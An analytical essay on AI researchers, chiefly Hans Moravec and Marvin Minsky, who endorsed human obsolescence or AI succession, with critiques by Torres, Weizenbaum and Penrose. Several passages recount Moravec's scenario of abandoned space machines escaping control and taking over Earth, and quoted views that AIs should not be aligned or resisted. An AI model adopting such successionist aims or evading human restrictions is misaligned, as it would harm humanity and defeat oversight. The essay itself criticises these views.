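# AI researchers who welcomed human obsolescence, from Moravec and de Garis to the 2020s

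## What it means to welcome human obsolescence

Human obsolescence means that machines do everything humans do, and do it better, so that nothing depends on humans any longer. Many people have forecast it, but far fewer have called it acceptable or good. From the 1980s on, those few included some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, three of whom developed most of the arguments for this view.

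In 1979, as a doctoral student at Stanford, Hans Moravec got the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, to cross a room full of chairs without human help. He joined Carnegie Mellon University the next year and made his academic career at its Robotics Institute. His book *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, descended through culture rather than genes.

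Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) built SNARC, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, in 1951. In 1959 he and John McCarthy founded the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that grew into its AI Laboratory. He expected people to gradually turn into machines, and thought they would be better off as a result.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian, spent most of the 1990s at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, where he evolved neural networks in electronic hardware, hoping to build an artificial brain. He later held posts in Belgium, the United States and China. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than any human. He sided with the builders, though with some dread.

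In the 2020s Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward), took up such views. So did Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started the "effective accelerationism" movement, and Dan Faggella, a market researcher who organises symposia on AI as a "worthy successor" to humanity.

Whether these researchers agree with one another depends on which outcome each has in mind and what attitude each takes toward it, though their critics often lump them together.

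### Obsolescence, succession, merger, extinction

Ruxandra Teslo reports in *Building an unpopular world* (2026) that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that advances in AI would leave nearly every human permanently unemployable and reliant on government welfare. This forecast describes obsolescence alone. People would have no economic function, but they would be alive and supported, and a human government might still set the terms of that support.

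AI succession, by contrast, is the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. It could happen without obsolescence if machines ruled over humans who still did useful work. *Handing over humanity* (2026) opens with Teslo's conversation with an employee of a big AI company, who expected humanity to end up permanently disempowered under the rule of an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He thought this much better than "what I actually fear most, which is that we might all die".

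Merger means gradually turning humans into machines through implants, replacement brain parts or uploading (copying or moving a human mind into a computer). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted it with extinction in a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Altman wrote that humans can be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or they can work out "what a successful merge looks like". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.) The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* cites an interview from a year earlier in which he called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it.

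The Truthdig article cites the same passages as proof that Altman's best case is itself human extinction, since beings made of software would no longer be members of the species. Altman and his critic disagree less about what would happen than about whom to count as human. The philosopher Émile Torres had already raised this problem in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Transhumanists, who want to re-engineer the species, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with the right capacities, such as consciousness. By that definition, the last biological human could die without humanity going extinct. It is clearer to reserve "extinction" for the end of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes after, and to ask separately whether what comes after makes up for the loss.

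Some people think something human would live on in machines even if people never merged with them. Sigal Samuel describes one person with this view in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The man, a researcher at a major AI company, told her at Faggella's New York symposium in 2025 that it was fine if humans did not survive. He reasoned that developers had trained the machines on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

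### From forecast to endorsement

Being unconcerned about a machine victory is different from hoping for one, and reports on the same essay can leave readers unsure which attitude its subjects hold. In 2025 David A. Price wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about AI researchers whom he called "cheerful apocalyptics". In the headline of *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot described them as "unconcerned" about a machine victory. Landymore's report on the essay was headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but in the text Landymore wrote only that they were "pretty okay with" it.

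One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a person would prevent the outcome if doing so required no sacrifice.

Someone can predict human obsolescence without welcoming it, and Lin's remarks are an example. He described mass unemployability as a plain fact, and when the interviewer said people would be angry, he agreed, saying, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." Teslo notes how little emotion he showed and acknowledges that one could take it for indifference. But his calm doesn't show that he approved, and when he said people should be angry with him, he was at least not claiming that the result would be good for them.

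The employee who expected rule by AI gave a clearer answer. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, adding that nobody could stop superintelligence at this point. He is resigned to an outcome he would prevent if he could.

Approving of human obsolescence means, at a minimum, being willing to let it happen even if one could stop it. The researcher at the New York symposium comes close with his cheerful remark, "on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it". Strictly, though, "okay" expresses only a lack of objection, and a person can accept something without wanting it. Moravec was clearer. In a 1989 article, which Torres quotes in Truthdig, he presented himself as a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final hundred years, and who then offers advice on "how to help the process along".

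Urging others not to resist goes a step further, because it concerns what everyone else should do. Sutton did this in July 2023, when he said that AI could "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession"; *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a cover story in the magazine *Jacobin*, quotes both lines. This advice alone doesn't prove approval, since someone might give it because they think resistance is futile or would make things worse. But Sutton's other statements indicate that he does approve. He told *Jacobin* that humanity's light and understanding "can go on without meat humans", and when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

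The last form of welcome is working to bring the outcome about. In December 2022 someone asked Verdon on X whether the consciousness that his movement wished to preserve had to be human. He replied that it did not, and that he was "personally working on transducing the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". This form of welcome requires intention. Lin also builds AI, and may contribute more to human obsolescence than Verdon ever will, but he does not claim that result as his purpose. If contributing were enough, everyone at an AI company would qualify, including people who took the job because the prospect of obsolescence frightened them.

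Some statements leave unclear whether the speaker welcomes human obsolescence. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took this as a wish to see machines replace the species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. That reading is natural, because "success" implies approval and Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear, when he hoped that humans were *not* just the boot loader for digital superintelligence but found it increasingly probable that they were. But in the 2026 post Musk did not say what would happen to humans. Someone who expects them to travel with the machines, or to stay comfortably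 at home, could have written it too, so the outcome he approved of may be well short of extinction.

### The word "successionist", and whom it leaves out

Since about 2025, writers have called much of this "AI successionism". The label was in use by October of that year, when the forum post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* appeared, and Samuel introduced it to a general readership in a May 2026 Vox article. She defines AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution". They believe that AIs could become morally superior to humans, so they conclude that it is wrong to restrain them, or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand the world over to them, even if humans then die out.

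This definition is demanding because it requires a belief about moral worth, a rejection of control, a recommendation to hand over the world and a readiness to accept extinction. It excludes people who oppose resistance only because they think it hopeless, and people who want AIs to rule but insist that humans survive. To compare people over four decades, it is more useful to define a successionist more loosely, as anyone who holds that AI succession is good or that nobody should resist it. Moravec, Minsky and de Garis did not call themselves successionists, and neither did some of the people Samuel met in New York. Those people included transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going on better hardware, and a biologist who wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to direct its own evolution. The biologist accepted that only a select group of people would make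 it through.

Torres objects to the label for nearly the opposite reason, that it covers too few people. In "AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading (6 October 2026), they argue that it draws attention to one faction and leaves a larger one unnoticed. Successionists in Samuel's sense want to build new, autonomous minds that "simply displace us like an invasive species let loose on an island". But most adherents of what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, a cluster of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism, want the beings of the future to be transformed humans. They hope to share in that future by merging with machines or uploading themselves, and many of them heatedly reject AI successionism. Torres regards both sides as "pro-extinctionists", people whose plans lead to the end of the human species, who disagree about what should come next.

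The technology investor Peter Thiel is an example of what Torres has in mind. In a *New York Times* interview that Torres discusses in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length and said yes when Douthat asked again. He then immediately called for a transformation of human beings that would reach the heart, the mind and the "whole body". Samuel's definition would miss this view because it doesn't involve displacement by alien machines. The definition would also miss Minsky, whose future consists of people who have become machines, so Torres is right on this point.

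The second part of the objection is harder to accept. Torres divides the agenda into two steps. Humans first create or become a new, posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Those who want both steps hold the "replacement view". Those who want the first but reject the second hold the "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side. Torres argues that coexistence is not a real option. Once posthumans ran the world, they would have no reason to keep humans, who would be irrelevant to its science, economy and politics but would still consume resources that posthumans could put to better use.

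People whom nobody needs have little bargaining power, and good intentions in 2026 will not bind anyone in a later century. But the argument that posthumans would remove humans assumes that they would treat uselessness as a reason to do so, and humans do not always treat one another that way. Posthumans who were once human might also have parents or children who had declined the transformation. A defender of coexistence can also reply that designers should build care for humans into the machines from the start. It is uncertain whether that would work, and much AI safety research is an attempt to find out.

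Even if Torres's forecast is right, it shows where the coexistence view may lead, not what its holders approve of. Someone who wants posthumans and humans to live together, and is wrong about whether they can, has made a mistake, perhaps an unforgivable one, but has not endorsed extinction. Three of the people Torres lists would probably reject the description "pro-extinctionist". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but he also warned of the risks, and Torres grants that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Altman has posted that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone and that nobody should build it.

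Denials are not conclusive either. In one issue of their newsletter, the effective accelerationists denied wanting to get rid of humans: "We are humans, and we love humans." In another, they wrote that the movement "isn't human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness would do. Torres suspects that the friendlier version is marketing, which is a reasonable suspicion given Verdon's remark about inorganic matter. In a case like this, the evidence comes from the person's other statements, and a general argument about what posthumans would do adds little.

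Torres's pairs can also be combined in different ways. A person may want new machines to take over and humans to live on under them, which is displacement with coexistence. Another may want everyone uploaded and no biological humans left, which is transformation with replacement. The line between transformation and displacement is less clear in Moravec's case, because he counted machines built from scratch as humanity's children.

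### Butler, Turing, Good and Shannon

The forecast is much older than the field of AI. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist. Writing under the pen name Cellarius, Butler applied the new theory of evolution to levers, clocks and steam engines and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected humans to become the inferior race, though not necessarily to suffer by it. Man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off for being tame. Yet Butler wanted every machine destroyed. "War to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them," he wrote, adding that if readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

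lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, files the letter as a proposal to give up machine technology. Integral World, a site for essays on philosophy, hears some irony in it, and that seems right for a call to smash every machine. In neither reading does Butler welcome the succession. He supplied the prediction, and the word "successors", to people who later drew the opposite moral.

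Alan Turing knew Butler's work. In a 1951 talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester, he asked listeners to suppose for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as they do in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing was making a conditional prediction, and he neither recommended the outcome nor told anyone to accept it. In another broadcast that year he called the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote" (quoted in the essay *Mocking AI Panic*), and he thought it could reasonably make people anxious.

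I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, went a little further. In 1959 he described machines that design better machines, and he wanted their makers to give them "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was considering what would follow if that failed and men became "redundant and ultimately extinct", the progression from obsolescence to extinction that Torres predicts. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good reasoned that if the machines were not conscious, their society would be pointless and have zero utility, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. But many human societies had kept most of their members in misery, and he gave those societies negative utility, which made the unconscious machine society preferable to them. He did not rank it above a decent human future, and he hoped for safeguards.

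Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, is the only one of the four who sided with the machines. In a remark that people usually trace to a 1987 interview with the magazine *Omni*, he imagined a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and said he was rooting for the machines. Butler had made the same comparison 124 years earlier, but with a call to arms against the machines. Rooting for a side means wanting it to win, so Shannon's remark counts as an endorsement, though perhaps a playful one. He endorsed a future in which humans survive, as dogs have, but are outclassed and no longer in charge. The remark contains no argument for preferring that future.

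## Machines as humanity's children: Moravec

Shannon gave no reason for rooting for the machines. A year later, in *Mind Children*, Moravec did. He argued that the machines would be humanity's offspring, and that parents should be glad when their offspring outdo them. He never set the argument out in numbered steps, but his writings from 1987 to 1999 rely on four claims:

1. Culture now evolves faster than genes.
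2. Machines will be able to carry culture on without human bodies.
3. Whatever carries human culture forward is humanity's offspring.
4. Parents should make way for their offspring.

If all four claims are true, humans should make way for machines. Evidence can count for or against the claims about how fast culture changes and what machines will be able to do. Whether the machines are our offspring depends on what makes something a child, and the claim about parents is a moral one.

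### Culture, genes and clay

People get their genes once, at conception, from two parents, but they can learn a skill from anyone at any age and improve it before passing it on. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that humans began as organisms defined almost completely by their genes, but had come to rely as well on a fast-growing body of information outside the genes. In the passage, reproduced by the online library organism.earth, he says people keep this information in their nervous systems, in libraries and, most importantly, in computers. He thought printing and later inventions had made it flow faster, and so evolve faster.

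Some scientists now defend much the same claim. In a 2025 paper in the journal *BioScience*, the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood, both of the University of Maine, argued that culture was overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025) quotes Waring's explanation that culture solves problems much more rapidly than genetic evolution does. Someone with poor eyesight, for example, buys glasses instead of waiting for natural selection to improve the human eye. The magazine Nautilus quotes a blunter statement from Wood: "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast." The two men drew on existing evidence from anthropology, biology and history, so their paper offers a theory about the trend more than a measurement of it.

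According to McCall in *Discover* magazine, Waring and Wood speculate that genes will become "secondary structures" under the control of culture. Those genes would still carry the design of the human body, whereas Moravec expected culture to do without the body.

Culture has always needed people to maintain it, for example by printing books and teaching others to read them. Moravec thought this dependence would soon end because almost every essential human function, physical or mental, would have an artificial counterpart. A robot that combined these counterparts could build and improve further robots "without us, and without the genes that built us", and human DNA would then be "out of a job".

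He called this a genetic takeover. The phrase was the title of a 1982 book by the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued, according to the online essay *Memetic Takeover*, that the Earth had already been through several. Cairns-Smith is best known for proposing that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which passed on flaws in their structure as they grew. In his account, some of these crystals used organic molecules, which eventually copied themselves so well that they no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought machines would outgrow their need for humans in the same way. *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), written for a 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, developed the idea. In lines quoted by Truthdig, he called human society the machines' "biological scaffolding" and wrote that the genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted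 themselves".

Moravec presented machines as both rivals and children, as when he described the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". But a takeover only makes the successor a rival, and nobody would call DNA the child of clay. To count the machines as children, he needed to say which part of a human being they descend from.

Moravec thought machines descend from the human mind. In *Mind Children* he described an "uneasy truce between mind and body" that breaks down at death. A dead person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what the person learned is lost. A machine that could preserve and extend what people know would be an heir to the mind, as children are to the genes.

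This argument is Moravec's best support for calling machines offspring, and much of it is true. A retired surgeon has skills that no textbook records. But human children inherit from minds too. They learn their parents' language, and often their trade, religion and jokes, and they learn more from teachers and books. Machines might preserve far more of a mind than children do, which would be a reason to build them. It would not show that culture had to leave human beings behind, since people and machines can share the same culture.

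### Retirement at birth

In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec told Charles Platt, a science fiction writer who visited him in Pittsburgh, how machines would replace their human parents. *Superhumanism*, Platt's article, begins Moravec's forecast with a robot that can find its way around a cluttered house. By about 2010 robots would have enough general competence to clean bathrooms and repair cars. By 2020 they would learn from their own performance, as separate programs generated internal rewards and punishments that shaped what each robot liked to do. By 2030 they would rehearse tasks in simulation, using a model of the world that included people, so a robot would handle a vase carefully because its owner would be angry if it broke. The next generation would add intelligence to this personality, and by around 2040 "there will be no job that people can do better than robots".

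Moravec proposed to give people without jobs a pension. He reasoned that industry already supports retired people indirectly, and that a fully automated industry would create so much wealth that everyone could retire at birth. Governments would tax the robot-run corporations and pay the money out as lifelong social security.

Moravec had described the transition to the artist and writer Dike Blair in an earlier interview, *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about 1993. The government would lower the retirement age one bracket at a time, as automation pushed each group out of work, until it had retired "the entire human race". Poor countries would tax the robot companies that settled there. Moravec pointed to Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where natural resources had made almost everybody rich. He acknowledged that this was the redistribution practised in socialist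 societies and that it went against his free-market reflexes. But he saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when even at their best they could not compete with the machines.

The comparison with the Gulf states leaves out that Moravec's corporations, unlike oil fields, could hide their profits, look for gaps in the tax code or move to the asteroid belt. Platt asked Moravec whether corporations programmed to compete wouldn't exploit loopholes in the laws that humans had written into them, as existing businesses do. Moravec conceded that a malfunction might produce a "rogue corporation". He said the law-abiding corporations would have to suppress it, by economic means or by force, and antitrust clauses would break up any corporation that grew dangerously large. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the system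 still seemed fundamentally unstable.

"It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that making the machines and the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

People living on Moravec's pension would have no jobs to fall back on, and the police would be robot corporations with the same drive to compete as the ones they policed. According to *Robots* (1999), The Futurist's summary of Moravec's book *Robot*, people would own these corporations only nominally, and it is hard to see what they could do if the payments stopped. The summary also reports Moravec's musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

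In the story he told Platt, however, the rules fail without any robot breaking them. Robots need no air and can work in zero gravity, so the corporations would move some of their operations into space, where minerals and sunlight are abundant and there are no regulations about noise or safety. A small "seed colony" could build everything it needed, including copies of itself. At first the parent corporation on Earth would control the colony, and humans would control the corporation. "But now suppose a company goes out of business," Moravec said. Its research division would remain in space unsupervised, and the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

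From then on the machines evolve by competition. They convert the nearby matter into more machines and use up the available sunlight. Open warfare is rare, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", so the machines that think best with the least material do best. Moravec told Blair that the robots at the edge of this expansion would resemble frontiersmen, while those hemmed in behind them would be more like white-collar workers, who compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. Because matter is worth more to them as a computer than as a limb, they gradually turn themselves into almost pure computation.

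The sphere of computing matter grows until it reaches Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He also doubted that it would be the end of anybody. The machines would be able to trace atomic events backwards in time and re-create human civilisation as a simulation as often as they liked, using data compression to leave out redundant information. In an excerpt from his next book, which Blair printed, Moravec wrote that entire alien biospheres might also live on inside the machines' cyberspace without noticing any change.

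Even if a copy of this kind would be the same person, which is a question about uploading, the machines would have to want to make it. Moravec thought they would because humans are their past, and they would be interested in that past as people are interested in the origins of life on Earth. But biologists who study the origins of life don't usually feel obliged to make room for bacteria, so the machines' interest in humans might not lead them to make room for us.

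### What makes a machine an heir

The machines that reach Earth in this story descend from equipment that a bankrupt company left behind, not from the household robots that people had bought, trained and lived with. Moravec told Platt that a household robot would love its owner, because its makers would have programmed it to, and would explain why something its owner wanted to do was a bad idea. Such a robot would be the machine most like somebody's child. But the machines in space, free to develop at their own pace, soon outstrip the ones on Earth. When they take the planet for their own purposes, they presumably sweep aside the household robots along with humanity.

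In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would come from people, learn human skills and share human aims and values. The winning machines in space do come from people, in the sense that humans built their ancestors. They have also learned human engineering and probably a great deal of human science.

It is much less clear that they share human values. Platt suggested on Moravec's behalf that they should, because they would develop from human programming just as a child grows from its parents' DNA. But competition would select among the traits passed down through that programming. An instruction to pay taxes or to spare an owner's feelings would use up resources in the asteroid belt without bringing any in, so machines that had lost it would tend to crowd out those that kept it. The drive to compete, which also came from people, would survive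 because it would bring in the resources needed to sustain it, but most parents hope to pass on other values.

Moravec was right that a child need not share its parents' genes, as adoption shows. He had no biological children himself, but his wife already had two when he met her, and he told Platt that he had "inherited them as stepchildren". An adopted child belongs to a family because the parents take responsibility for it and bring it up, and the bond can survive even if the child comes to reject everything they believe. A household robot might join a family in a similar way. But nobody brings up the machines in the asteroid belt, and their last human connection is with the company that abandoned them.

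A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asks whether someone who built a child from electronic components, designing much of it personally, would care about its future. The commenter also asks whether a famous author would feel more parental affection for a biological child who is antagonistic and has never loved them, or for strangers whose lives the author's books have changed for the better. Many people would care about the electronic child, and some authors surely feel something parental toward their readers, which supports Moravec up to a point. But the abandoned machines might resemble neither the electronic child, whom the parent made with care, nor the readers, who took something of the author's to heart.

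A pupil may be a better model, because teaching is one of the main ways people pass on culture. Good teachers hope their pupils will surpass them, and a pupil can remain heir to a tradition while rejecting most of the teacher's conclusions. By this standard, machines that carried on human mathematics would be heirs to it. The comparison suits today's language models, which learn from data, better than it suits the machines Moravec had in mind. He had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules for specific abilities, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a report on a profile of him in *New York* magazine. But a pupil inherits only the teacher's subject, and nobody thinks a professor should move out of their house, let alone die, to make room for a brilliant student.

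The machines in space are in some ways like Australia's cane toads, which people introduced for a purpose but nobody regards as the country's children. Scientists brought the toads to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles but spread across northern Australia, poisoning many of the native animals that tried to eat them.

Moravec's machines likewise descend from something that people introduced for a purpose, and they escape human control, thrive where nothing holds them back and displace the locals. He even used ecological language, calling the machines "wildlife" and, in the book manuscript that Platt mentions, calling humans "Earth's small-minded biological natives". Torres's comparison of AI successors to an invasive species let loose on an island fits Moravec's story well. The main difference is that the machines, unlike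 the toads, would bring human science with them.

A defender of Moravec could reply that values always drift. A medieval monk would approve of little in modern Europe, yet modern Europeans are still the heirs of medieval Christendom. This is a fair point, but it stretches "offspring" to mean only that one thing came from another through a long chain of causes. The machines would be humanity's offspring in that sense whatever they were like, and it would be hard to say why anyone should make way for them on that account. Making way starts to sound reasonable if "offspring" means those whom parents have raised and in whom they can recognise something they cared about, but the machines that inherit the Earth in Moravec's story may not be offspring in that sense. His argument needs the word to mean the same thing when he classifies the machines and when he tells humans what they owe them.

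Moravec could repair the argument by calling machines heirs only if they carry on what people care about. He came close to this in *The Universal Robot* (1991), when he described what humanity might produce as "a worthy successor", the phrase that Faggella's symposia now use. "Worthy" implies that some successors would be unworthy. But the repair makes the endorsement conditional. Nobody could know in advance whether to welcome the machines, and in the same paper Moravec expected robots that started out as slaves to develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

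### Making way

Even if the machines are humanity's children, it doesn't automatically follow that humanity should leave. In *Mind Children*, as Infobae reports, people benefit from the machines' labour for a while, until the machines go off to seek their own fortunes and their aged parents quietly fade away. Moravec was more cheerful in *Robot*, where he said people would want the machines to outdistance them, as parents want their children to. While promoting the book, he said he could imagine no more exalted role for humanity than to produce artificial offspring that surpassed it as far as possible.

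When Platt suggested that the machines would cause humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does for the adults before them.

Moravec's comparison with generations, though appealing, fails because the machines would take over from living children as well as their parents. When human children take over from their parents, the parents have usually lived their lives, and the children are human beings who will live theirs. "Aged parents" describes humanity as a whole, as if the species were a single aging person, but most people alive at the time would be far from old, and some would be young children. They are humanity's offspring too, and if parents should make way for their offspring, these children have at least as good a claim to the future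 as the machines.

Most parents also choose to have children, or at least know that they are having them, but only a small part of humanity would design the machines. Moravec thought the market would take care of consent, because nobody would have to buy a housecleaning robot, or the later models that could learn and then claimed to be conscious. But someone who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to let the descendants of another company's mining equipment have the planet. When Platt asked about people who did not love progress, Moravec said, "They'll get used to it." He did not believe people could refuse progress anyway.

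Moravec had other reasons for wanting humanity to change into something else. He told Platt that Earth will not stay hospitable forever, because sooner or later there will be an ice age, an incurable disease, an unstable sun or a large comet, and beings that had changed themselves "in the most fundamental way" could survive it. This is a good reason to want descendants who can live elsewhere, but it doesn't require humans to give way to them before such a disaster. He also asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". That has little to do with parenthood, since someone tired of human life as it is could welcome the machines even if humans hadn't built them.

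Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later became a critic of his own field, attacked Moravec's vision harder than anyone else Platt quotes. As a boy he had fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a debate that Moravec never forgot, Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec later told Dan Kagan-Kans of *New York* magazine that he had replied, in Infobae's paraphrase, that no species lasts forever.

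This is true, but it does not answer Weizenbaum's objection. Everyone dies eventually, but that is not a defence to murder. Weizenbaum objected to the idea that people might bring about humanity's end, and Moravec had written in 1989 of helping it along.

Still, genocide is the wrong word for what Moravec described. It means a deliberate attempt to destroy a group, whereas in his scenario everyone retires in comfort before a takeover that no human plans. He showed no hatred of anyone. The more serious complaint is that he could so easily contemplate everyone alive disappearing without asking whether it wronged them. His reply to Weizenbaum is an example, and Weizenbaum's alarm is understandable given his history.

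The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* in "Matter Over Mind" (*The New York Review of Books*, 1990), and Platt notes that he twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". Penrose also objected on theoretical grounds to the programme of building minds in computers. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he had argued that conscious understanding is not a form of computation, so no computer could have it, however powerful. He relied mainly on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose held that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, and must therefore be doing something other than following the rules.

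If Penrose is right, Moravec's machines could store the whole of human culture and understand none of it, so no one would really inherit it. Many logicians and AI researchers reject his argument, saying that mathematicians may also be following rules whose consistency they cannot prove. But the worry doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. I. J. Good, who had no objection in principle to thinking machines, also thought that a society of machines would be pointless if none of them were conscious.

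Moravec had an answer to such doubts. A robot that served people would need models of their feelings, he told Blair, and it could apply the same models to itself. If it watched from the outside its own efforts to make its owner happy, it would conclude, "I was loving." He thought that this would be "very close to human consciousness". According to Platt, he sidestepped whether such a robot would be conscious and asked how anyone could prove that it wasn't. Perhaps nobody could, though nobody could prove that it was conscious either. This uncertainty may be a good reason to treat a robot kindly, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the world to robots.

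In the 2026 interview Moravec, then 77, still maintained that humans would have to make way. In 1995 he had told Platt that writing the machines' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. By 2026, according to Infobae, he thought restrictions would not work very well, because neural networks were already finding ways around them. He expected the machines to follow their own path and said they would have to evolve alongside one another and whatever else was around. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he sees the replacement of humans as a natural change of generations and does not consider it evil, but admits it could end in an Oedipal conflict.

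## Turning humans into machines: Minsky

Minsky offered living people a part in the future as machines, whereas Moravec expected machines to eventually displace the people who built them. In the *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that biology could never fix what was wrong with human bodies and brains, so people would end up replacing both.

### Bodies and brains that wear out

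Minsky noted that the average life span had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in developed countries, but the longest lives still ended at around 115. That ceiling was slightly too low, since Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, was already 119 when the essay came out and lived to 122. He blamed the limit on natural selection, which favours whoever leaves the most descendants and does little for animals whose young no longer need them. One species of Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Humans outlive other primates, and he suggested this may be because human infants are so helpless that they needed grandparents as well as parents.

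Curing every disease would not solve the problem, because cells make random mistakes in thousands of chemical processes. To repair large-scale damage, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where, much as computers keep spare copies of their most important programs. No animal has evolved one. Minsky supposed that such thorough error correction would stop mutation, leaving the animal's descendants unable to adapt.

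He therefore turned from repairing the body to replacing its parts. "Hearts are merely clever pumps," he wrote, and he described muscles and bones as motors and beams. Brains are harder to replace, because someone who swapped their brain for another would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". Surgeons would have to replace the brain piece by piece, so that the rest of it could retrain each new part.

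Minsky wanted brains to be better as well as longer-lasting. He doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, and he thought even the best prodigies learned no more than twice as fast as everyone else. He suggested that engineers might begin by running millions of microscopic electrodes into the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They would then attach new abilities elsewhere and finally replace every part. "Needless to say," he added, "in doing so, we'll be making ourselves into machines."

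Minsky expected nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to supply the parts. A million construction machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. He estimated that the brain has some hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. At the same rate, assembling that many parts would take about 28 hours. The construction machines, which nobody has built yet, would build one another. If one machine copied itself in a week, and every copy did the same, there would be a billion of them after 30 weeks.

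### A lifetime of learning in 26 minutes

Minsky cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research to show how little people learn. Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. In every experiment, people could sustain at most about two bits of learning a second, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day would learn about 3.15 billion bits in a hundred years. That is roughly 400 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc.

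Minsky put the complete works of Shakespeare at 130 million bits, which would take just over four years to memorise at this rate. His figure looks too high, because a plain text file of the works has about 5.5 million characters, or 44 million bits, which would take about 17 months.

Landauer's estimate does not mean that a compact disc could hold a person, because it covers only what people could show they remembered in a test. Minsky admitted that nobody had well-founded figures for skills such as painting or skiing. The brain has about 30,000 synapses for each of those three billion bits, and some of those synapses presumably have to do with a person's temper or sense of humour, which memory tests don't measure. Minsky planned to copy how the parts of the brain work, and the relevant number for that is the hundred trillion synapses.

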